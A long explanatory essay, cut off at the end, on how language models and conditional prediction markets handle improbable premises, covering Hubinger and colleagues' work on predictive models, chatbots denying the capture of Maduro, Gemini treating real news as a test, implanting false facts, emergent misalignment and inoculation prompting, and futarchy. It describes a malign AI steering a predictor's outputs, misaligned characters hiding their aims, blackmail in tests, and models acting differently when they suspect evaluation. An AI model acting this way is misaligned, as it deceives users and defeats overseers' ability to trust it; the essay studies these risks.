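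The tax example depends on the premises excluding one another. A country has only one main tax at a time, so an AI that introduces a land tax can't also make a premise about a different main tax true in the same month. But it could publish a fake solution under each of ten different titles. This is another reason to expect q to be higher for documents than for policies.

### A floor from simulations

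The model might also assign some probability to its data coming from a computer simulation. Hubinger and colleagues call this *anthropic capture*. A future malign AI could run many simulations of the model's situation to influence its predictions. If that probability is high enough, the model may predict that the simulation's operators are about to change the world in some arbitrary way. The malign AI can then steer the model's output by making such changes.

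The model could hold this suspicion from the start, or it could acquire it from an improbable premise, since remarkable coincidences are easy to arrange in a simulation. The probability of being in a simulation therefore sets another lower limit on how probable a premise must be to be safe. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being in a simulation whose operators would produce the premise. Added to the 1 in 10,000 for a malign AI in the ordinary world, this raises the limit from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The premise with a 1 in 100 chance, which seemed fairly safe, now has a 10 per cent probability of involving interference. A simulation without interference would not matter, because events in it would unfold as they do in the real world.

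Hubinger and colleagues think this floor is harder to lower than the other one. A user can lower the other by asking about a period when a malign AI was less likely to exist, but any evidence the user supplies could also appear in a simulation. They would prefer a model that considers only the physical process by which people collected its training data. Such a model wouldn't predict what simulated cameras show, because those aren't the cameras that recorded its data. A model that considers every process that could have generated its data is more likely to predict simulated observations. Finding out which kind of model one has would probably require looking inside it. In their analysis, james.lucassen and evhub assume that the model can't consider being in a simulation.

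### A milder difference

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a reason the predicted world might be less strange. A model told of extremely good alignment research in the present could infer that other parts of the world also differ from what it expected. It might predict a world where alignment research as a whole is further along, which would make a solution much less surprising. Hubinger and colleagues say this would limit how improbable the scenario is, and therefore how weird the predictions get.

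In the formula, the milder difference adds to r because it is another ordinary route to the solution. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 100 chance to alignment research being far more advanced than it had estimated, and a 1 in 10 chance to such a world producing the solution. This route has a probability of 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the malign AI. The posterior probability of the malign AI falls from 99 to 9 per cent, even though the probability of a sudden breakthrough without that more advanced research is still one in a million.

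Whether this helps in practice depends on how much information the model has about the field. A model with only rough information about alignment research can easily treat the field as ten years ahead. If its training data covers almost every paper and what the leading researchers were working on last month, that much extra progress is hard to reconcile with the data, except perhaps as secret work at a company. As with the earthquake, a more dramatic explanation may then be more likely. Hubinger and colleagues mention that developers could filter out the training data that makes the premise implausible, provided the model doesn't then start to predict the filtering.

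### Safe only where things were already safe

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking a model to predict the future is very unsafe if misaligned AIs are likely to exist in that future, and safe if they are unlikely to, in which case people were probably going to be safe anyway. Unless somebody finds a way to make asking safe even when misaligned AIs are likely, the method does not lower the overall risk from AI. They therefore spend much of the paper on premises that would make a malign author less likely, and they also consider letting a random number decide whether anyone reads the output.

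This conclusion seems too strong for requests that don't reach far into the future. The earlier analysis by james.lucassen and evhub compares carrying out a plan with asking a model to predict a world in which the plan has succeeded. If the plan has a chance c of success without a malign AI, and q is 1, the chance that the prediction comes from an ordinary world is

(1 − m)c / ((1 − m)c + m).

Suppose a plan has a 10 per cent chance of producing an alignment solution, and a model puts the probability that a malign AI already exists, m, at 10 per cent. If a malign AI would always produce an apparent solution, asking the model for the plan's successful result gives a genuine one with probability 0.09 / 0.19, or 47 per cent. Asking for a success excludes the worlds where the plan failed, which outweighs the added risk of a malign author. With m at 10 per cent, asking is better than carrying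 out the plan whenever the plan's chance of success is below 89 per cent. Once m reaches 50 per cent, asking is never better.

On these figures, the world is neither already safe nor doomed, and the method still helps a great deal. A user may even be right to go below the floor if the alternatives are bad enough. With m at 1 in 10,000, asking for the result of a one in a million plan has about a 1 per cent chance of yielding a genuine solution. That is ten thousand times better than the chance of success from trying the plan. In the other 99 per cent of cases, however, the user reads a text written by a malign AI, so someone with a different plan that has an even chance of success should use that plan instead. Lucassen and Hubinger advise staying well away from such improbable premises, because using them would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

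Their calculation assumes that the real world contains no malign AI and that any solution from an ordinary world works. It also covers only malign AIs that exist at the start of the predicted period. They expect that a world left to run for a thousand years would probably build one, while ten years might be fine. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore much harder to avoid for long research programmes, which would be the most valuable to predict.

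### Later views

The worry has held people's interest longer than the proposal has. Rubi Hudson, one of the paper's five authors, reported in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that the ideas had largely failed to gain traction and that most of the authors had moved on to other work, though Hudson still thought the approach was promising. One commenter on the post still thought about the paper often and described a predictive model that predicts the output of a deceptive AI as "a huge and important problem".

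In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger says that experience has supported the paper's claim that training a model only to predict produces a predictor rather than an agent with its own goals. He lowered his probability of a catastrophe from misalignment that arises in pre-training alone from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. But he still believes that greater capability changes which characters a model is likely to portray.

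Hubinger's example has four such characters. Two are AIs of less than human ability, one aligned and one misaligned, with traits from fiction about AI. The other two are superintelligences, one aligned and one misaligned, with traits based on the model's guess about how real ones would behave. Developers now train models further by rewarding success at tasks. This training favours the less capable characters while the model is too weak to imitate a superintelligence well, but starts to favour the superintelligences as the model improves. Hubinger thinks that most misaligned behaviour seen so far, such as blackmail in tests, resembles the fictional characters, and that a misaligned superintelligent character could hide its aims much better. The demand for high performance makes a more capable and possibly hostile source more likely, as the premise of an excellent paper did in 2023.

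Another commenter on Hudson's post called the safety proposal "extremely dubious", arguing that it would beat ordinary training on human feedback only if models responded to premises almost exactly as the theory describes and users knew which premise a given prompt conveys. The commenter added that people might have to leave a useful model idle while they waited for a larger, riskier one that could do the same work by prediction. Hudson mostly agreed about current models but expected developers to build the larger ones anyway.

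If models don't respond to premises in this way, both the benefit and the danger are smaller. A model can treat an improbable paper as fiction, or just continue in the style of the prompt, without inferring a malign author. Hudson acknowledged that a model that predicts the real world well may need extra training to predict from unlikely events or an altered past.

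## What language models do with an improbable premise

Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their premises on GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models from 2022. The tests were informal and the models were weak by today's standards, but the outputs include several explanations for an unlikely text.

### Transcripts from GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued that there is unfortunately no single solution, and added general remarks about defining goals. This is a reasonable prediction, because a paper with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. The researchers then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, which changed the likely author to the Alignment Research Center, a research group. This time the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The researchers note that they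 still couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just at a paper that claims one.

In another transcript, a slightly older model, text-davinci-002, was given the title "The future of AI" and wrote five bland paragraphs about jobs and misuse. The researchers then had it complete the words "This article was written by", and it added "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly below the title, without the article, it added "Sophia". The model might therefore have inferred an AI author from the style of the article it had just produced, which would be a small-scale example of back inference.

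Hubinger and colleagues mention other explanations. A line about the author so late in an article may itself be typical of AI writers, and OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, which could have biased it toward describing itself as an AI. When Hubinger and colleagues later tried to replicate their transcripts, the outputs were different, even though they had set the model to pick the most probable continuation each time.

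Hubinger and colleagues also asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article with a date after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text indicated the period. The model may have inferred that news from the future must be fake, but its answers were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again with the date 2100. It also accepted reports of snow in New York in July and of Democratic success in midterm elections in a year without any. Hubinger and colleagues only tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They had already removed a different example with a future date from their paper because the effect wasn't clearly real.

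Back inference requires sensible probabilities for unlikely events, since the model has to compare one unlikely explanation with another. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests a more basic ability, whether language models give possible but unlikely events a higher probability than impossible ones. In one pair of sentences, a car gets a parking ticket from a delinquent in the first and from a stamp in the second. The models did not reliably give the possible sentence a higher probability, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. A model's probability for a sentence also depends on the wording, so these errors don't prove that the model represents the world poorly. But they make it doubtful that the same probabilities could show whether a coup or a freak vote in parliament is the more likely reason for a land tax.

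### Fiction, prompts and tests

A model can also account for an improbable report without assuming anything strange about the world, because the report may be fiction or a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the likeliest continuation of a prompt could be more of the prompt, in which case a minister who asked about a tax would get a longer question instead of an answer. If the model treats the text as its own earlier output, any continuation is a correct prediction, because the model is predicting what it will write itself. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to deal with these last two problems for commercial reasons, since a model with either one is of little use. They see less commercial pressure to stop models from predicting malign AIs.

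Newer models have applied some of these readings to true reports. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro about current events in early 2026 and looked at the reasoning that preceded each answer. In that reasoning, when asked who leads the Department of War, the model attributed search results mentioning a second Trump term to "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the leading language models, it described the newest ones as fictional. When asked about the vice-president hosting a talk show, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that somebody was testing it on invented scenarios. It treated the correct date in the prompt as further evidence of a test.

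According to *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer even when it treated the news as invented, so someone who read only the answers would not find out that it had. Treating the news as invented does little harm when the search results contain the answer, as they did for the Department of War. But a forecast of a new tax's effects has to come from the model's own picture of the world, so whether the model treats the premise as real could matter much more.

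*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* also reports that the model often treated ordinary use as an evaluation. This may be partly because its training data ended before late 2025, so much of its training text about that period was probably speculation or fiction.

Once a model considers a test likely, more evidence may not convince it that a surprising event is real. Suppose it gives the event a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and a test with fabricated reports of the event a prior probability of 1 in 100. The test is then ten times as likely as the event, and further reports don't change this ratio because the tester could have fabricated those too. The possibility of a test therefore sets a probability floor, just as a malign AI does, although here the model wrongly infers something unusual about the conversation rather than about the world.

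### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026) reports that the free versions of Claude and Gemini gave up-to-date answers, and that Gemini cited 15 sources. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, denied that the capture had happened.

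The chatbots that denied the news also explained why somebody might ask about it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes ChatGPT's explanations to Wired, which were sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and confusion of sanctions or rhetoric with military action. Perplexity suggested misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Some users offered screenshots of the news as proof, but Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that the chatbots dismissed these as fakes or rumours.

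Rzeczpospolita reports that this version of ChatGPT has training data ending in September 2024, which would give it some grounds for doubt. To use invented numbers, suppose the prior odds of a capture are 1 to 999, and such a question is fifty times as likely after a real capture as without one. The posterior odds are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5 per cent. If the model then finds an article on a major newspaper's site, and such an article is a thousand times as likely after a real capture, the odds become about 50 to 1 and the probability 98 per cent. On these figures, the model should at first doubt that the capture happened, without flatly denying it, and should accept it after one search.

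*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) attributes the wrong answer to the missing search rather than to any inference about the user. When researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, although OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computing power and rely on old data. Improbability could still have contributed if it made the question look fraudulent, but the companies don't disclose how their systems make these decisions. Levante-EMV adds that programmers have given chatbots rules to question sensitive political claims, to stop hoaxes from spreading. Such rules could produce a denial without any estimate of how likely the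 event was.

Rejecting a premise is often the right response. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when Russia had shelled it. This question has the same form as Wired's, and every chatbot rejected its premise. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

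The Maduro case also looks unusual compared with the results of a larger test on recent news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February. The best chatbots answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent when they had to answer in their own words. Most news is less surprising than the capture of a president, so the high scores don't rule out that chatbots do particularly badly on improbable events.

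*Trump Asked Grok About Potential Blowback Before Kidnapping Venezuela's President* (Novak, 2026) relays a Time magazine report that relies on an unnamed official. According to this official, a month before the capture, Donald Trump asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many people would probably celebrate. Time reports that people celebrated in the streets after the capture.

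If the account is accurate, Grok took a very unlikely policy as given and answered the question. But the answer depends mostly on Maduro's popularity, and he was equally unpopular whatever the reason for his capture, so the exchange can't show whether Grok inferred anything about that reason. The answer to a question about oil prices or the risk of a wider war would have depended more on the reason.

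### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured more directly what a model does with a false premise. They placed an invented fact in a marked section of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, then asked questions whose answers depended on that fact. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in either the answer or its reasoning.

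On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates the model's intermediate calculations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly when the original model processed text that assumed the false fact than they did without the fact. So the model could reason from the premise while keeping it separate from what it otherwise treated as true.

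This matters for the minister because a model that treats a land tax as something the user has supplied may work out the tax's consequences without inferring how the country came to adopt it. The forecast may then leave out the coup. This is roughly how an economist handles a hypothetical question, and it differs from conditioning on the tax in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

Sutradhar and Roger had another model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the invented facts were true. They then trained Qwen3-8B to continue from each fact to documents about it. On facts not used in this training, the success rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and to 86 per cent after 10,000. The internal signs of falsehood also fell to about the level for true facts.

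In one example, the trained model invented authorities that supported the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. It gave the improbable premise an ordinary history that involved no conspiracy or hostile AI. The training documents may have encouraged this, since they described worlds in which the facts were unremarkable. Similar training might therefore reduce the bias in a policy forecast, but Sutradhar and Roger didn't test policy forecasts.

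The method worked less well for facts dated after the model's training data. The model had no earlier information about those events and more often attributed them to the prompt. A tax that the government adopts next March would be one such fact. The trained model also gave up false facts fairly easily when a user challenged it, and more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

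### Insecure code and the reason for it

Other evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their finding that the models then began to behave badly when answering general questions too, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

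The code was also insecure in the educational version, but the apparent reason for it was different. Flawed code that nobody asked for is evidence of a careless or malicious author. Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious rather than careless start at 1 to 1,000, and each flawed program is twice as likely to come from a malicious one. After ten programs the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1. But if a user has requested flawed code for a class, a well-meaning assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 no matter how many examples follow.

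Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. It adjusts the model to make the training examples more probable, and one way to do this would be to shift the model toward a malicious character. If the model mainly predicts the replies of one character, as Marks and colleagues hold, that shift would also affect its answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Inoculation prompting*, a technique from late 2025, adds an instruction that explains the bad conduct during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the top of every example. When they removed the instruction, the models very rarely misbehaved. The instruction isn't an innocent reason for writing insecure code, but it does explain the code, so the examples give less reason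 to infer that the assistant is also malicious without the instruction.

The models had still learned the behaviour, and it returned easily when the researchers gave the instruction "You are evil." This would be expected if the models had tied the behaviour to its stated reason. But bad behaviour also returned with instructions about code, including "You write secure code." Writing secure code does not suggest malice, so an inferred reason explains this result poorly. The models may just have learned to associate the behaviour with certain kinds of instruction.

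Wichers and colleagues (2025), cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), found that an instruction protects better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. This finding is also open to both interpretations. One explanation is that a weak instruction accounts for only part of the conduct and leaves the rest as evidence about the assistant's character. A simpler one is that if the instruction already makes the model misbehave, it has little to learn from the examples, so training changes it less. In *Inoculation Adapters*, some instructions often failed to bring out the misconduct, perhaps because the models rejected harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and settled on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

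Telling a model how to take a text doesn't always help, either. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) reports on research into "negation neglect", in which models absorbed false statements from their training data even when the data included repeated warnings, in varied wording, that the statements were false. A careful reader would have inferred why the statements were there and discounted them.

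The fine-tuning experiments therefore moderately support the claim that the apparent reason a text was written affects what a model learns from it. They are much weaker evidence about how a model handles policy questions, because fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model over many examples, while a minister supplies one premise in a prompt without changing the model.

### Asking for a high score

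The consequences of back inference are easier to calculate for models that play games. A *return-conditioned* model learns from records of past play, each with its final score. The user specifies a high score, and the model predicts the actions that go with it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that this fails when the score depends partly on chance.

In a simple example, a player can take 5 points for certain or gamble. The gamble pays 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Suppose half the players in the records gamble. Every record with a score of 10 contains a gamble, so a model that has to produce a score of 10 will gamble too:

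P(gamble | score = 10) = 1.

Its average score is then

E[score | gamble] = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

A user who asks for 10 points gets 1 on average, while a user who asks for 5 gets 5. The model correctly infers that players who scored 10 gambled and were lucky, but it can only reproduce the gamble. In the minister's case, a coup plays the same role as luck does here, because the premise makes it more probable but the decision does not cause it.

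Paster and colleagues proposed a remedy called ESPER. It groups the records so that the groups carry no information about luck, then replaces each score with its group's average. In the example, every gamble gets the label 1 and every safe choice the label 5, so asking for the highest available label produces the safe choice. On several new test tasks involving chance, ESPER's average scores matched the requested ones far better than ordinary return-conditioned models' did, and its best performance was also much higher. ESPER may fail if it can't learn a reasonably good model of how the environment responds to actions, and its training is sensitive to technical settings.

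*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023), by other researchers, continues this work by applying a return-conditioned model to driving, where the result depends partly on what other drivers happen to do. It cites a 2022 paper by Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues subtitled "Separating what you can control from what you cannot". A minister needs to make the same separation, but this is harder with countries than with games because nobody can replay a tax reform thousands of times to find out which part of the result was luck.

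### Forecasts from fine-tuned models

The GPT-3.5 models in the transcripts and the chatbots that answered questions about Venezuela had all undergone extensive fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that many fine-tuned models still work as predictive models. They are less sure that this holds for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. People who ask a hypothetical question probably prefer an answer that accepts the hypothesis. A model trained this way might therefore describe the effects of a land tax without mentioning a coup, even if it would have predicted one before fine-tuning.

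Developers train chatbots to be wary of false claims, so a chatbot might reject a premise that a purely predictive model would accept. Whether the chatbot accepts or rejects the premise, its answer would reflect what developers rewarded as well as what the model had inferred about the world, and results from one chatbot might not hold for the next version.

The experiments on false facts, insecure code and games don't settle how a chatbot would answer the minister. To test this directly, an experimenter could ask the same model to forecast growth and the probability of a coup after a land tax adopted within a month, and again after one adopted within ten years. In the worked example, the shorter deadline lowered the growth forecast from about +12 to −11 per cent because it made a coup much more likely. A model that infers reasons for adoption should show some movement in the same direction.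 If it treats both questions as economics exercises, its two growth forecasts should be similar, apart from any harm done by introducing the tax in a hurry.

The experimenter could then present the tax as a newspaper report and see whether the model labels it real. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) uses a suitable design. It tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on genuine articles and compares how often they wrongly label entertainment news and hard news as fake. Comparing reports of expected and unexpected government decisions in the same way would measure how much more often a model rejects a true report when the decision is improbable. The decisions would have to be more recent than the training data, and the models would have to work without web search, since otherwise they could recognise a decision or look it up.

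## Firing a chief executive: unlikely options in conditional markets

Economists proposed using betting markets to answer questions like the minister's long before anyone could ask a language model. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a certain event happens. If a contract pays $1 when unemployment falls and trades at 40 cents, the traders collectively put the probability of a fall at about 40 per cent. In a *conditional market*, the organiser refunds every bet unless somebody takes a particular decision, such as adopting a land tax.

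Let A be adoption of the tax and O a fall in unemployment. A trader who buys a contract at price p expects a profit of

P(A) × [P(O | A) − p],

because a refund brings neither gain nor loss. The expected profit is zero when p equals P(O | A), so a market with plenty of informed traders should settle there. A predictive model conditioned on the tax gives the same probability, with the same selection bias.

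The economist Robin Hanson has promoted these markets since 1999. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the betting site Manifold, describes his most ambitious version, a form of government called *futarchy*. Citizens would choose goals democratically, and the government would adopt the policies most likely to achieve them according to conditional markets.

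Companies could use the method too. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson pairs the decision "Dump CEO" with the company's stock price, and already lists selection bias as a potential problem. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson would, if he had the money, set up markets on the stock prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

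### A dismissal and a no-fly zone

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that conditional markets can't guide decisions, because their prices reflect what a decision indicates as well as what it causes. In one of Dynomight's imaginary cases, traders think that a successor would run Tesla slightly better than Elon Musk, so firing him would raise the share price a little. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. Traders will therefore bet on a low share price in the market conditional on his dismissal.

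The following numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary chair | Hostile chair |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that she fires Musk | 1% | 50% |
| Share price if she fires him | $306 | $206 |
| Share price if she keeps him | $300 | $200 |

Firing Musk adds $6 to the share price whatever the chair is like. But 72 per cent of dismissals come from a hostile chair, so the market conditional on dismissal settles at about $234. The market conditional on his staying is at about $297. Shareholders who compare the two prices will conclude that firing him costs them $64 a share.

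The error is this large because an ordinary chair would hardly ever fire him. If she were 30 per cent likely to fire him, the prices would be about $298 and $296, which would at least put the two options in the right order.

Dynomight also considers that a falling share price might cause the dismissal. The organiser can rule this out by making the bets conditional on a dismissal next week and settling them on the share price in six months. However, the chair's hostility comes before both the dismissal and the later share price, so the delay does not correct for it.

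Another of Dynomight's cases is a market on nuclear war, conditional on Donald Trump sending American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger that enforcing the zone would lead to direct combat with Russia. They would also infer from the decision that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might take other steps that could lead to war. The price would combine the two, so nobody could tell from it how much of the danger came from the no-fly zone.

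The problem can arise even when all the traders have the same information, as in an example from Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in every state the winner of the American election does not affect whether North Korea attacks the United States. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of the states. Hillary Clinton wins in two of those and Jeb Bush in the other two, and there is one attack under each. Rebels overthrow Kim in the remaining three states, where Clinton wins in one and Bush in two, and there are no attacks.

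The probability of an attack is therefore 2/7 whoever voters choose. But the market gives 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, because Clinton's victory is slightly better evidence that Kim is still in power. A commenter pointed out that this difference disappears if traders learn whether Kim is still in power before the election. The probability of an attack is then 1/2 under either candidate if he is, and zero if he isn't. Much of the later dispute is about whether market prices can always reflect the relevant news before the decision.

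### Two coins

Dynomight's best-known example has two coins and a market for each. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 per cent chance that it is always heads and a 41 per cent chance of always tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts are more expensive and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

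Someone who has to pick a coin with only this information should pick A. But a trader may do better with contracts on B, since other people could find out which kind of coin B is. If it always lands heads, they will bid up the price, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will collect $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Let d be the chance that the nature of coin B comes out before trading ends, and suppose the organiser flips B if it doesn't. At a price of v, a buyer breaks even when

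d × 0.59 × (1 − v) + (1 − d) × (0.59 − v) = 0,

which gives v = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41d). With no chance of discovery, a contract on B is worth 59 cents. At d = 4.1 per cent it is already worth slightly more than a contract on A, and at d = 50 per cent it is worth 74 cents.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up a real version of the market. According to Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the rules called for revealing the nature of coin B twenty-four hours before the market closed. Anyone who bought B before then could count on either a refund or a dollar. *Manifold becomes a battleground* reports that traders quickly pushed coin B to 90 per cent. Another user created derivative markets for both coins, hoping to close the gap, but it remained.

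The high price did not harm the decision, because everyone could see which coin was better by the time the market closed. Dynomight accepted this and proposed a version in which the price could lead to the wrong choice. Every day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market ends immediately, on a 2 the organiser reveals the nature of coin B, and on any other number trading continues. The market is as likely to end before the announcement as after it, so d is 50 per cent and coin B trades at around 74 cents. If the market ends first, the organiser flips coin B, which has a 59 per cent chance of heads, instead of the other coin, which has a 60 per cent chance.

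That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But coin B would still have the higher price if coin A had a 73 per cent chance of heads, and the mistake would then lower the chance by 14 points.

According to *Manifold becomes a battleground*, many users thought the test unfair. They objected that real traders never have exact odds for a policy, that news about one option doesn't usually arrive on a fixed date before the market closes, and that a government could base its decisions on several markets or on a council that follows them. The newsletter compares the two-coin market to gerrymandering. Gerrymandering can give a minority of voters a majority of seats, but few people treat it as proof that elections can't work. The comparison is fair about general welfare but less reassuring about any particular price, because a reader can't easily see whether traders were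 expecting news.

A later Manifold market let traders choose the moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. Their opponent fixed each move before trading began and could bet until twelve hours before the round ended. The traders won 4–3, a score that luck could easily produce. The newsletter expresses doubt that this was a meaningful test.

### Price, then information, then decision

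Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are biased, and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. But he replies that both markets have the same avoidable flaw, which is that the decision depends on information that comes out after traders set the price. If no information can arrive between the price and the decision, traders can't learn anything from the decision that the price doesn't already reflect.

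His post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the flaw with a company deciding whether to dump its chief executive. One axis of a graph shows the stock's value if he goes, and the other shows its value if he stays. Traders know only that the true point lies somewhere inside an oval, but the board will know the exact point when it decides. The same flaw appears in a simpler case with two possibilities and invented numbers. There is a two-thirds chance that the stock is worth $100 if he goes and $80 if he stays, and a one-third chance that it is worth $110 if he goes and $130 if he stays. On average the stock is worth about $103 if he goes and $97 if he stays, so on the traders' information the company should dump him. But the board will dump him in the first case and keep him in the second, so the conditional prices are $100 for dumping and $130 for keeping.

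Hanson says he designed his oval as a worst case by giving the board perfect information and choosing an especially bad correlation between the two values. He then plots many other correlations and concludes that the problem is "rare overall". This is a reason to trust conditional markets on decisions that could easily go either way, but it is weaker evidence for trusting them on an unlikely option. The market price conditional on dumping the chief executive is an average over the part of the oval where the board dumps him. If that part is a sliver at the edge, its average can be far from the centre.

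His remedies follow from the diagnosis. The company can let the market make the decision, or let people with inside information trade. It should also announce exactly when it will decide, measure prices over a short period just before then, and pay extra for information that arrives ahead of that period. If nobody can tell when the right moment will come, traders can have a third option at every step, which is to wait. (Hanson has also suggested leaving a few decisions to dice.)

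In the Tesla example, letting the market decide removes the whole bias. The dismissal then depends on the prices, so it gives no information about whether the chair is hostile, and the probability that she is remains 5 per cent either way. The shares are worth $301 if Musk goes and $295 if he stays, a difference equal to the true effect of $6. Inside trading would also remove the bias. If the chair is hostile and her bets make this plain, the prices become $206 and $200, which also differ by $6.

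Insider trading probably works best when the reasons for a decision are respectable, and in those cases a board or a government could just publish them. A chair who plans to ruin the company may not want to reveal the plan by trading, and a president is unlikely to trade on how his own mood might affect his decision. For the policies in the minister's questions, the people with the most relevant information may be plotting a coup, so they may also avoid trading on what they know.

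Letting the market decide avoids this weakness, but Dynomight argues that it has another. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of heads is 40 per cent. If the organiser will flip it only after a laser scan shows that heads is more likely than tails, and will otherwise refund buyers, a contract on heads is worth 60 cents. A market full of well-informed traders works like a less accurate scan, so an early buyer can rationally pay more than 40 cents even when the final price alone decides whether to flip.

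Hanson would say this follows the same sequence of price, then information, then decision, because the early buyer bets before the others have traded. The decision depends on the closing price, and by then there may be little left to learn. Dynomight concedes that a trader who knew nobody would trade afterwards would bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait for the last second.

### The bronze bull

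Another critic of futarchy argued in January 2026 that a market can by itself create a correlation between approving a policy and having a strong economy. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, a monument that would slightly harm the economy. Traders come to believe that the market approves monuments when other traders have good news about the economy and rejects them when the news is bad. Approval is then a sign of a strong economy, so contracts conditional on approval are worth more.

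To put invented numbers on this, let a strong and a weak economy be equally likely, with growth 10 points higher in the strong one, and let the bull lower growth by 1 point. If traders expect approval with a 60 per cent chance in a strong economy and a 40 per cent chance in a weak one, the gap between the two prices is

(0.6 − 0.4) × 10 − 1 = +1,

so the market approves the bull. If traders see bulls as a mark of desperation, the gap is −3 and the market rejects it. A useful bailout could fail in the same way because everyone takes bailouts to mean that a crisis is coming.

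Economists call a belief that sustains itself like this a *sunspot equilibrium*. The critic thinks it would last because it saves traders money. A trader with bad news about the economy would otherwise have to sell in both markets and tie up funds in the one that gets refunded. If everybody treats approval as good news, that trader can concentrate on the market for the option that bad news makes more likely. The effect should be strongest when information is scattered, which is also when a market is most useful.

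The argument seems much stronger for prices in the middle of trading than at the end. Just before the decision, traders can see both prices. If those prices already reflect what everyone has learned about the economy, traders learn nothing more about it from approval, and the two contracts should differ only by the harm the bull does. The critic's equations assume that approval goes with a strong economy instead of deriving this from the trading. But traders can never be certain that a price reflects everything others have learned, so some of the bias could remain at the close. Experiments could measure how much remains, and Hanson says he hopes to run some.

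### An option that nobody expects to win

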